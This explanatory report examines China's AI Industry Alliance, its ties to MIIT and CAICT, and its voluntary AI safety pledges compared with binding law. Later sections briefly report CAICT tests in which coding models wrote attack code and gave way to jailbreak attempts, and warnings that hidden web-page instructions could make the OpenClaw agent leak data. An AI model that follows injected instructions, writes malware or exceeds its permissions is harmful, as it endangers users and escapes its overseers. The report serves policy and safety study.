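# China's AI Industry Alliance and Industry Self-Regulation under State Guidance

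## What is the AI Industry Alliance, and how does the state guide it?

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟) is an association of companies, universities and state institutes that work on artificial intelligence. It was founded in October 2017 and has more than 1,400 members. Leading members include Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Like trade associations elsewhere, it mostly holds conferences, writes technical specifications, tests products and runs contests. It also drafts pledges on how companies should build AI. Seventeen companies signed the best known of these, the AI Safety Commitments, in December 2024.

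The usual Chinese term for such pledges is "self-discipline" (自律), meaning rules that an industry promises to follow, usually with official encouragement. In this case, the state also planned the alliance, and a research institute of the industry ministry runs it.

### Who answers to whom

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes China's technology industry and regulates part of it. One of the ministry's research institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests AI products and contributes to policy and legislation. CAICT's experts often publish articles that set out the ministry's view, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes.

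CAICT serves as the alliance's secretariat, and the two share staff. Caijing's *AIIA智慧文娱委员会成立会在京成功召开* (2026) reports on the launch of an alliance committee for AI in entertainment. Wang Aihua, who spoke there as the alliance's deputy secretary-general, is also CAICT's deputy chief engineer. Shi Lin, who presented the committee's work plan, heads the safety governance department at CAICT's AI institute.

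The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content and public AI services, is one of the alliance's official sponsors, but it also manages its own industry group, the China Cyberspace Security Association. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory leads a working group on safety evaluation there, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among its members. The CAC therefore has its own channel to the companies, while the AIIA is the industry ministry's.

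Accounts differ on who led the alliance's founding. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), name four central government bodies as leaders of the founding group: MIIT, the CAC, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. The introduction to New America's *Translation* (2019) of an early AIIA pledge instead names CAICT as the leader and describes the alliance as "pseudo-official".

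In *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*, a set of slides from CAICT and the alliance, Wang writes that the alliance was founded on 13 October 2017 "under the supervision" of the same four bodies. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, signed a partnership with the alliance in June 2025 and describes the four as the alliance's guides and CAICT as "an initiator". These accounts indicate that the ministries sponsored the alliance and still supervise it, while CAICT and other institutes set it up.

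The alliance's formal structure is ordinary. Wang's chart shows a general meeting of members, a council, a steering committee, an expert committee, a secretariat and ten working groups. Membership has three tiers, made up of vice-chairs, council members and ordinary members. The alliance had 241 members in November 2017. By its plenary meeting in February 2026, it had 1,439 members and 45 working groups, according to *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, a report by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. In 2025 alone, 337 members joined.

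The alliance still covers only a minority of the industry. China had more than 6,600 AI companies in June 2026, according to CAICT figures reported by China Daily (2026). Even if every alliance member were one of these companies, the alliance would include little more than a fifth of them.

### The industry alliance as a tool of government

Chinese governments at every level set up industry alliances (产业联盟). According to Luong and Arnold, a government sponsor typically establishes the alliance, gives it money and other policy support, and supervises its decisions. Companies join to make contacts with investors, officials and researchers, and because membership can bring subsidies. Hangzhou made participation in a local alliance a condition of certain research subsidies, and Wuhan reserved part of its AI investment subsidies for projects in which an alliance took part. Members can also share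 their views through working groups, which collect them and publish white papers.

A state-affiliated research centre counted 83 AI alliances in China in 2017, 117 in 2018 and 190 in 2019. The government's 2016 "Internet Plus" plan for AI had already provided for the AIIA. In July 2017, the national AI development plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to promote a joint alliance of companies, universities and institutes. The AIIA held its founding meeting three months later.

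Officials have openly described industry alliances as a way to promote growth. In 2012, Guangdong's provincial government called them "an important lever and vehicle for the government" in organising resources and upgrading production. At the AIIA's founding, Luo Wen, then a vice minister at MIIT, wanted it to act as a link to industry and a platform for cooperation. Two years later, Zhu Xiumei, an official in the ministry's science and technology department, described the government and the alliance together as a "matchmaker" between finance and companies. None of these officials mentioned restraint or safety, but the alliance, which was built for industrial policy, later took on the drafting of safety pledges.

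Local alliances still follow the same pattern. In Shanghai, city policy called for an AI alliance, the municipal economy commission guided its formation, and the state-owned firm INESA led 22 founders that included Baidu, Tencent and a Microsoft research unit, according to *上海仪电发起成立上海人工智能发展联盟*, a notice from the city's state-assets commission (Shanghai SASAC). Jiangsu province's robotics alliance started in June 2025 under the guidance of the provincial industry department and had nearly 300 members a year later (Xu, 2026, *江苏省具身智能机器人产业联盟换届大会召开，成员扩容至近300家*).

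The AIIA's formal description is "driven by the market and dominated by companies". Luong and Arnold tested this against the membership list on the alliance's website in March 2020, which named only 567 of the 630 members the alliance said it had. They coded each named member by hand, using company websites, media coverage and commercial databases. Of the 567 named members, 511 were companies, 31 were academic institutions and 21 were government bodies, a category that included state-affiliated think tanks.

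State-owned companies and government bodies together held nearly half of the alliance's 28 vice-chair positions, compared with 19 percent of the next tier and 9 percent of ordinary members. The vice-chairs included China Mobile, China Electronics Corporation, and China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation. The central government controls the leadership of large, strategic state-owned firms like these.

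This is decent evidence of who holds the senior seats, but weaker evidence of who makes the decisions. Nearly half of 28 is only about 13 organisations, and the study used a loose test of state ownership, counting any company with a state-affiliated shareholder. Luong and Arnold concede that state firms do not follow every order from above. They call it "reasonable to assume" that the alliance reflects the government's priorities more than the industry's where the two diverge, but they have few examples of such divergence. The best one concerns AI chips. The alliance argued that authoritative third parties such as itself should set standards, because standards launched by private companies would not win recognition. That fits the government's preference for central standards, but any standards body might make the same argument against its rivals.

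The list is also old, and the alliance has more than doubled since.

In 2018 the alliance held a medical AI competition, which iDeepWise (深思考人工智能) won. The company received a cash prize of 500,000 yuan (about $75,400), research subsidies of 6 million yuan over three years, and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. About three quarters of the package was investment rather than a gift. Luong and Arnold judge that such sums are not huge but could decide the fate of a young company, and that the government uses the contests to choose which companies to support. Good standing in the alliance may therefore be financially valuable to a start-up, but a giant such as Tencent may not have the same reason to please the alliance.

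More recent meetings give a better idea of how this guidance works. At the February 2026 plenary, Gan Xiaobin, a deputy director-general at MIIT, set out the ministry's four priorities, one of which included stronger industry self-regulation. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, then gave the alliance five tasks for the year, the last of which was to reinforce industry self-discipline, SESEC reported. A former MIIT vice minister, Wang Jiangping, chairs the alliance's strategic committee. In April, another MIIT official gave the keynote at the next plenary, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*. Wei Kai, who had presented the alliance's annual report in February, reported there on the ministry's AI standards committee as its secretary general. In these accounts, the ministry presents its priorities to the members and staff of its institute,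 CAICT, turn them into a work programme, without anyone issuing an order.

Industry alliances are neither new nor unique to China, according to Luong and Arnold. Chinese officials studied those of the United States, the European Union and Japan to copy their strengths, and the United States has brought government agencies, universities and private companies together for research since the start of the Cold War. Luong and Arnold find that China's alliances differ in how tightly they are controlled. The sponsor plans centrally and supervises decisions, and the country's leaders also want private companies to unite around the Communist Party and its aims. Some alliances help with "Party building", which can mean brokering agreements that bring Party officials and committees into the governance of private members.

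But their examples of Party building come from local alliances, not the AIIA. They also do not compare the AIIA in detail with a particular foreign body. The case that the AIIA itself is state-guided rests on its four official sponsors, its secretariat and the make-up of its top tier. These are enough to call it a state-guided body, but they do not show that companies have no say in what it produces.

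### Self-discipline and 安全

Chinese industry pledges predate the AI industry. Their model is an internet pledge that the Internet Society of China, an industry body, launched on 16 March 2002. It gives a good idea of what people who use the term "self-discipline" mean by it. More than 300 organisations, including Yahoo's Chinese-language site, had signed by the time of *China Internet Portals Sign Pact*, an Associated Press report in Government Technology.

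Officials helped to collect the signatures. Tencent (2002) announced that it and 20 other Guangdong companies had signed at an event that the province's communications administration helped to organise.

The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC) provides an English text of the pledge, *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002). Signatories first promised to observe the state's laws, regulations and policies on the internet. They would not post or spread information that might endanger state security or social stability, and they would monitor what users published and promptly remove harmful material. Companies that provided internet access would inspect foreign and domestic websites and block those that spread such material. Signatories also made promises on fair competition, users' privacy and copyright.

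The Internet Society was responsible for carrying out the pledge. It informed members of laws and policies and reported their wishes to the government. Any signatory could report another for a breach, and the Society could investigate. Its penalties were mild, since it could only circulate its findings among the members or remove the offender from the list. Signatories could also leave. Anyone who thought the Society was acting unfairly could complain to the authority above it.

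The pledge drew its force from the law behind it, since penalties like these could hardly have frightened anyone. In July 2002 the Committee to Protect Journalists reported the pledge alongside new binding rules on online news in *New regulations require Internet companies to censor news* (2002), and its director, Ann Cooper, condemned the government's efforts "to force private Internet companies to censor themselves". CECC recorded a second pledge in December 2003, in which Sina, Sohu, Netease and dozens of other news sites promised to "voluntarily submit to government administration and public supervision". That phrase is consistent with 自律, though it looks like a contradiction to an English reader. The word does not imply that the state stays out, and a company disciplines itself when it takes on, in its own name, duties that the state wants it to perform.

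Translators render 自律 as either "self-regulation" or "self-discipline", and the second is closer. The AIIA's first AI pledge, a 2019 draft, used 自律 in its title.

The other term that needs care is 安全 (ānquán), which means both "safety" and "security". New America's translators rendered it as "secure/safe". The AI Safety Benchmark, a set of 400,000 test questions that CAICT built with the alliance's committee on 安全 governance, shows how broad the term is. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* says the benchmark covers leaks of personal data and company secrets, bias, insults, politically sensitive content, illegal content, and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers. In Chinese, 安全 covers all of these, while an American laboratory would probably divide them among a security team, a content policy team and an alignment team, which tries to keep a model's aims in line with human ones.

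The word often appears with 可控, "controllable", which is also ambiguous. Chinese policymakers often seem to use it to mean sovereign control over AI rather than an engineer's ability to stop a system that misbehaves, although the 2019 draft explicitly stated the engineering meaning.

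## What have companies promised beyond what the law requires?

China's main binding rules for chatbots and similar products are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. The CAC issued them jointly with six other bodies, including MIIT. These rules already required some of what companies later promised through the alliance.

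### What the law already requires

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Providers must keep out prohibited content, such as incitement to subversion, obscenity and false information. They must take steps against discrimination, train on lawfully sourced data, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal information. They must also keep users' inputs confidential, label generated images and video, handle complaints and report illegal content to the authorities.

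Regulators can require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms. Penalties come mostly from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and industry associations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The CAC added this exemption after public comments on an April 2023 draft, according to *平衡与发展*, by the Han Kun lawyers Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (2023). The lawyers thought it would greatly lighten the burden on companies still developing a model, and reassure those that only wanted AI tools for their own staff. The exemption also lets a laboratory train a powerful model and use it internally without any duty under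 the Interim Measures. If the laboratory later offers a service to the public, the rules on training data apply.

Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. China already applied this criterion to recommendation algorithms in 2022, as the Han Kun lawyers Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026) note in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. In practice, it covers publicly available chatbots and image generators.

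Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) describes the filing process as close to licensing. The assessment tests the model with a bank of questions covering risks listed in a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The regulator also gets access to the model before launch to check its performance. Both the provincial and national cyberspace authorities must then approve it.

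The TC260 document focuses on content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. It also mentions long-term risks such as deception and self-replication. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang likewise describe the Interim Measures as aimed at public-facing services, particularly the safety of their content.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed filing. The total reached 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Applications that only call a filed model go through a lighter procedure with the local cyberspace office, and 955 had done so by the same date. Once live, an application must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

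The Interim Measures mention industry bodies only twice, in the exemption for research and in an article that supports cooperation among associations, companies and universities on innovation, data, applications and "risk prevention". Neither passage lets an association write rules, test models or punish members. The AIIA's pledges therefore have no legal force under the Interim Measures, although drafting them fits under "risk prevention".

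### The six commitments compared with the law

The AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain a short preamble and six one-paragraph promises. The table compares the promises with the nearest duties in the Interim Measures.

| Promise | Nearest legal duty | What the promise adds | Relation to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety teams and risk management | None | A named leader, a specialist team, risk "baselines", safeguards for open-source releases, risk management from development onwards | Covers a gap |
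| 2. Model testing | Security assessment for services that could sway the public (Article 17) | Red-teaming before a release or update; tests of reasoning and of use in fields such as healthcare and finance | Extends |
| 3. Data security | Lawful, good-quality training data (Article 7); confidential user inputs (Article 11) | Defences against data poisoning; encryption and access controls | Mostly repeats |
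| 4. Infrastructure security | Safe and stable service (Article 13) | Regular penetration tests; a plan for incidents | Mostly repeats, in more detail |
| 5. Transparency | Disclosure of intended users and uses (Article 10); explanations to regulators (Article 19) | Public information on a model's limits and risks, and on the company's safety measures | Extends |
| 6. Frontier safety research | None | Research on risks from agents and robots; publication of results | Covers a gap |

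The promise on safety teams adds the most to what the law requires. It commits companies to manage risk across "the entire AI development and deployment life cycle", which includes the research and internal use that the Interim Measures exempt. It also covers open-source releases, which the Interim Measures do not mention. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to name someone responsible for network security, but that person need not have any say over what a model can do.

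The promises are loosely worded. Companies promise "appropriate" safeguards for open-source models and "realistic" risk baselines. The Chinese phrase translated as "realistic", 符合实际需求, is closer to "that meet actual needs", and each company decides what its needs are. A company could set a very weak baseline and still keep the promise.

Signatories promise to red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make them behave harmfully. This testing is broader than the legal assessment because it covers models as well as public services, and checks for more than forbidden content. But the legal assessment is stricter because the regulator examines the model and can refuse approval. Under the pledge, the company's own testers do the work, and the company doesn't have to hold the model back, whatever they find.

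Much of the testing promise also reads like ordinary quality control. It gives priority to how well large models understand, reason and make decisions, and to how they perform in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A hospital would want to know that a model is reliable, but the text does not raise the separate question of whether the same model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

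The promises on data and infrastructure add the least to existing law. The Personal Information Protection Law already lists encryption among the measures companies should take, and the Cybersecurity Law already requires plans for security incidents. The pledge adds some engineering detail, such as a promise to detect data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the training data. But its data promise leaves out copyright and the requirement that training data come from lawful sources, both of which the law covers.

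It is less clear whether the pledge goes beyond the law on transparency. The Interim Measures already require providers to make their services more transparent and to disclose whom they are for, but the detailed explanations go to regulators on request. Under the pledge, companies would tell the public about a model's limitations and risks, and about their own safety arrangements. This would go beyond the law if the disclosures were specific.

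The Interim Measures encourage work on algorithms and chips but do not require anyone to study safety. Signatories go further and promise to assess the risks of frontier applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and in embodied AI such as robots. They do not say how much research they will do or by when.

The pledge contains very little about what a model may say, which is the main subject of the law. Unlike the internet industry's 2002 pledge, it includes no promise to obey the state's laws or remove harmful posts. The text offers little evidence that Chinese self-discipline is censorship under another name, perhaps because filing already covers content.

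### Who signed

The published list uses companies' legal names, and the English version in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, turns DeepSeek into "DeepQuest". Under their familiar names, the 17 first signatories are:

- **Large technology companies:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine.
- **Developers of large models:** 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI.
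- **Older AI and security companies:** 360, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime.
- **State-owned telecoms groups:** China Mobile and China Telecom, the latter through its AI subsidiary.

Zhipu had also signed the international Seoul Commitments seven months earlier.

Five more companies had joined by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found this on a new website run by CAICT and the alliance. None of the five is mainly a developer of large models.

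Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, was not among these 22, though it seems to have been interested in AI safety. Concordia AI reports that the heads of Moonshot, Baichuan, ModelBest and Zhipu all spoke about safety at a conference in Beijing in June 2024. Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions", and Baichuan's compared the most advanced AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Of the four companies, only Zhipu was on the list a year later.

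### The July 2025 revision

The pledge changed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, led the release of a seven-part Commitments Framework alongside representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state institute. CAICT published the text in Chinese and English as *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025).

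The Commitments Framework appeared in the name of a different body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutes that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. An official of the state planning commission told the conference that CnAISDA's founders had set it up "with the support of the government". The framework builds on the AIIA's text, and CAICT was in charge of both documents, but it is not purely an AIIA pledge.

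It is somewhat unclear who has promised what. In the preamble, CnAISDA's members launch the commitments, but those members are institutes, not companies. CAICT says it will work with "signatory companies" to put the new version into practice, but its release does not list them or report that the original 17 signed again.

The first five promises stayed essentially the same. The sixth, on frontier research, is now stronger on misuse but weaker on systems that go wrong by themselves. It now includes preventing risks in "frontier fields", where signatories are to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI systems, and preventing abuse in "high-risk scenarios". The new text dropped the references to agents, embodied AI, bias and discrimination, along with "uncontrollable elements", the phrase in the original that came closest to the fear of losing control of an AI system.

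The companies' pledge does not define "frontier fields" or "high-risk scenarios", although CAICT had specific dangers it could have named. At the same session, Yu warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Around the time of the conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped present the Commitments Framework, released its own risk management framework, written with Concordia AI. That document sets red lines and early warning signs for named dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. The pledge contains no red lines or warning signs, so it doesn't establish which test results should worry a signatory.

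In the new seventh promise, on international cooperation, companies commit to join global discussions on AI safety, share good practice, educate the public and help close the gap between countries with and without AI. These aims are reasonable, but a company could partly meet them by attending a conference.

The Chinese version describes self-discipline as key to winning "society's trust" (社会信任), while the English version refers to the trust of "the international community". Together with the seventh promise, this difference suggests that CAICT wrote partly for foreign readers, though a loose translation could also explain it.

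### Pledges on agents

In 2026 the drafting moved on to agents. Companies signed at least three pledges about them, and only the earliest was the AIIA's own.

Thirteen companies signed the pledge in early February, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The alliance had been preparing for it since late 2024, when it held workshops with CAICT on dangers such as cyberattacks by agents. The pledge was timely, because an agent called OpenClaw soon spread rapidly through China and prompted a series of official security warnings. However, Concordia AI mentions the pledge only in passing, without quoting it or naming the companies. This shows that the pledge exists, but not whether the companies promised more than the law requires.

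The Internet Society of China, the body behind the 2002 pledge, released the next one in July, covering how AI agents collect, process and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine were among its 31 first signatories, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). CAICT was also involved, since its chief engineer, Wei Ran, explained the contents at the launch. Ifeng Tech's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026) describes the pact as an attempt to fill a gap, because there were no rules of this kind specifically for agents.

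The third and broadest is the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development (智能体发展自律公约), which 20 organisations launched at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November. CAICT led the drafting, and the China Federation of Internet Societies organised it. The founders include Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi, according to Kuai Keji's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), which relays CAICT's announcement. Press reports do not name DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax or Moonshot as founders. The announcement does not mention the AIIA.

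The convention is unusually explicit that it carries out a task in a state policy document on agents, which calls for stronger industry self-discipline. Caijing gives the same account. The Interim Measures of 2023 had made no such request, but by 2026 the government was asking for self-discipline in writing, and a state institute was drafting the convention with the companies.

Several of the convention's eight measures are about building a market. They cover shared infrastructure that lets agents find and connect to one another, common technical standards, wider use in industry and easier access to the technology. Others cover trust between agents, security, governance and users' rights.

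*热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (Cui Shuang, 2026), a report for the state-run Science and Technology Daily, sets out the security measure. Signatories are to assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they run, control their behaviour and build automatic cut-offs for abnormal activity. They will "strive" to ensure that models, plug-ins and add-on skills come from reliable sources, and they will share information about risks and handle them jointly. The dangers it names are agents that exceed their permissions, leaks of private data and loss of control over an agent's behaviour (行为失控). The last of these is a concern that disappeared from the Commitments Framework in 2025 and is stated more plainly here.

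This goes further than the Interim Measures, which mainly cover the content that a model generates and barely address what an agent does with someone's files or money. The governance measure is more traditional, as it largely commits the companies to following rules that already bind them. They promise to develop ways to test agents for compliance, make sure that agents obey the law and public morals, and refuse to use them for algorithmic exploitation or shady online trades, according to Yicai's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026).

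Part of the convention also covers connections between agents from different companies and platforms. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told Cui that these connections were still in technical trials. The companies agreed on principles before they had much business in this area to restrain, which probably made the principles easier to sign.

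## How are the promises meant to work, and have they?

The alliance has no power to punish a company that breaks its promises, so it needs other ways to influence what companies do. In its July 2025 statement on the Commitments Framework, CAICT named two, saying it would work with signatories through disclosure and testing. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, adds common benchmarks and the exchange of information about risks.

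Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argues that the alliance's pledges foreshadow binding rules. Concordia AI's coverage of the OpenClaw scare in early 2026 suggests that the alliance can also help companies coordinate quickly, a more urgent form of the information sharing that CAICT recommends.

### From pledge to law

Singer's argument starts with the alliance's first AI pledge, the Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline. The alliance published a draft on 31 May 2019 and took comments until 30 June. Most of the 18 articles, which New America translated, are broad principles. Signatories would ensure that people could supervise AI systems and promptly take control of them. They would make algorithms explainable, protect privacy and keep testing for discrimination by race, gender, age or religion. Under two other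 articles, they would conduct ethics reviews and work on standards to make such principles measurable. New America thought it unclear whether every member would sign a final version.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) says that working groups led by CAICT officials created the pledge and made recommendations in 2019 and 2020. According to Singer, these recommendations "formed the foundation" for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If so, the 2024 commitments might also indicate what future law will require. But Singer makes the claim in a few sentences and does not trace any clause from the pledge to the rules.

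The pledge overlaps only partly with the rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and those on deepfakes, which took effect in January 2023. Both sets of rules require providers to have a system for ethics review. The algorithm rules also encourage transparency and forbid unreasonable differences in how providers treat customers. The earlier pledge covered these themes in general terms but did not include the rules' most distinctive duties, which are to file algorithms with the regulator, let users switch off personalised recommendations and label synthetic media.

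The CAC led the drafting of both sets of rules, while the alliance belongs mainly to MIIT. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher on Chinese AI policy, names MIIT as the best counterpart for American officials on applications and related industry standards. If the alliance has influence, it is more likely to be over technical standards than over the CAC's rules.

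Ethics review is a better test because MIIT was in charge. On 2 April 2026, the ministry and nine other bodies issued final measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they go ahead, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). An earlier draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that qualification. Institutions can delegate a review to an outside service centre. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts, and a centre that did the first review may not carry out the second.

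The 2019 pledge covered all this in the words "implement ethical reviews". It left open who would do the reviewing, at what stage, and which projects needed the most scrutiny. The 2026 measures specify all three, but they came seven years later, and the alliance was not the only body working on the subject. The national AI plan of 2017 had already called for attention to ethics. In 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology led work on general rules for ethics review in science, which covered AI research. The 2026 measures seem to derive more from those rules than from the pledge. The order of events fits Singer's argument, but it would also fit equally well if the pledge and the law both came from the state's own programme.

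CAICT's influence is easier to see once a rule exists. CAICT and another state institute plan to write standards for the ethics measures, covering risk assessment, committees, review procedures and reviewers' skills. CAICT has also said it will explore setting up a review centre. It could therefore go from backing the voluntary promise to writing much of the detail of the binding version and carrying out reviews under it.

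Something similar may be happening with the AI Safety Commitments. CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, with requirements for organisation, processes and controls. The standard resembles the first of the six promises, which covers safety teams and risk management.

Ten of the 17 original signatories also contributed to the generative AI safety standards that took effect in November 2025, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). However, the signatories include most of China's large developers, so a standards committee would probably want their help even without a pledge.

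By July 2026, little of what the commitments add had become law. In a DigiChina *Forum* collection on that month's World AI Conference, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group described China's requirements for foundation models (the large general models on which companies build their products) as "modest". In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. Such rules would resemble the commitments, but Schaefer based the forecast on a speech by Xi Jinping, not on anything the companies had signed.

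### Disclosure

If companies publish what they do about safety in enough detail, rivals can copy the better practices and outsiders can see which companies have done less than they promised.

CAICT began by asking signatories to submit information by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used in safety evaluations, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It planned to compile the best practices into a guide for the industry. It also encouraged companies to share their methods of evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how those companies will handle more dangerous models. Concordia AI took the request as a sign that CAICT was serious about seeing the commitments carried out.

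The published result was much less detailed. The website that listed the new signatories in July 2025 carried only brief summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found them relatively generic and learned little from them about individual companies. A safety team looking for a better way to test its model would need far more detail, as would a journalist checking whether a particular company had kept its promises.

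CAICT's January 2026 report gives a few named examples, but these are also brief. China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI risks in its infrastructure, services and applications. Alibaba identified compliance points for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property, and applies them throughout a product's life. Tencent and Alibaba have set up AI safety governance bodies, but the report gives no further detail about them. It presents all of these measures as good management and does not link them to the commitments.

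Sources also appear to conflict on whether DeepSeek took part. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes the company as "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments" that July. But Concordia AI reported only additions to the list of signatories, which suggests DeepSeek remained on it.

CAICT's own figures may explain the difference. It counts 22 signatories, 18 of which disclosed their practices in July 2025, so DeepSeek could have remained a signatory and been one of the four that did not. But the figures do not identify those four, and AI Frontiers does not say whether DeepSeek was missing from the signatures, the disclosures or the event itself. Neither account shows that DeepSeek withdrew from the pledge.

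Eighteen out of 22 is a good response to a voluntary request. It would be more impressive if the companies had revealed more.

### Testing

CAICT can test many Chinese models without relying on what companies tell it, because the developers release them for anyone to download. In November 2025 it published full results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which had all signed the commitments.

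The testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* explains. They asked the models to turn written requests into code, rewrite existing code and explain code in words. CAICT rated the risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

The worst results came from written requests. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards, and resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. CAICT also found errors in the models' explanations of code, but considered this less open to misuse.

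These figures are the most specific public evidence about the signatories' models. Either the developers' own tests missed these weaknesses or the developers knew about them and released the models anyway, and the pledge allows both. Some of the models may also be older than the pledge. CAICT was testing models that people had already downloaded, so a developer can improve the next version but cannot repair those copies.

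It is hard to tell whether the tests led to any improvement. Concordia AI notes that CAICT has usually published its benchmark results without naming the products. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, and a developer could still use its own results to fix a problem. But customers cannot tell which product to avoid, and outsiders cannot check whether a weak product later improves.

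The tests have also covered less than CAICT planned. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests for agents and for sectors such as energy, finance and transport.

During 2025, however, CAICT published results only on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 were on agents that run on a user's own device. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new subjects.

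CAICT's priorities partly explain the gap. In a report released with the coding results, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term, though it still recommended long-term monitoring. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president had warned about it four months earlier.

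CAICT acknowledged in its January 2026 report that the industry has no authoritative common benchmark and that results from different institutions are hard to compare. Six months later, another institute under MIIT started recruiting companies to build its own benchmark, covering 31 risks. It said that current frameworks did not meet the need, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. A rival benchmark might produce better tests, but it could also let companies cite whichever result suits them.

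### The OpenClaw scare

The AI agent OpenClaw gave the alliance a more urgent problem. On 5 February 2026, MIIT warned through its vulnerability database that some versions had "relatively high security risks". In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make the agent leak data, that plug-ins could be malicious, and that the agent could misunderstand what its user wanted. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the agent's lobster mascot, and the phrase passed a million views on the social network RedNote.

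Concordia AI reports that the alliance concentrated on cloud providers, collecting their best practices and running security tests. This was sensible because a cloud provider can change the default settings for thousands of customers at once, whereas a public warning works only if each customer acts on it. The alliance also had a head start from its earlier standards and pledge on agents.

CAICT researchers, with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University, also disclosed a vulnerability in OpenClaw and published a patch.

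A month before the first warning, CAICT had complained that companies had no common platform for sharing vulnerabilities, past cases and defences, so most of them faced new risks without learning from others' experience. They also had no agreed procedure for reporting and fixing problems. The work with cloud providers met some of this need, at least for one product.

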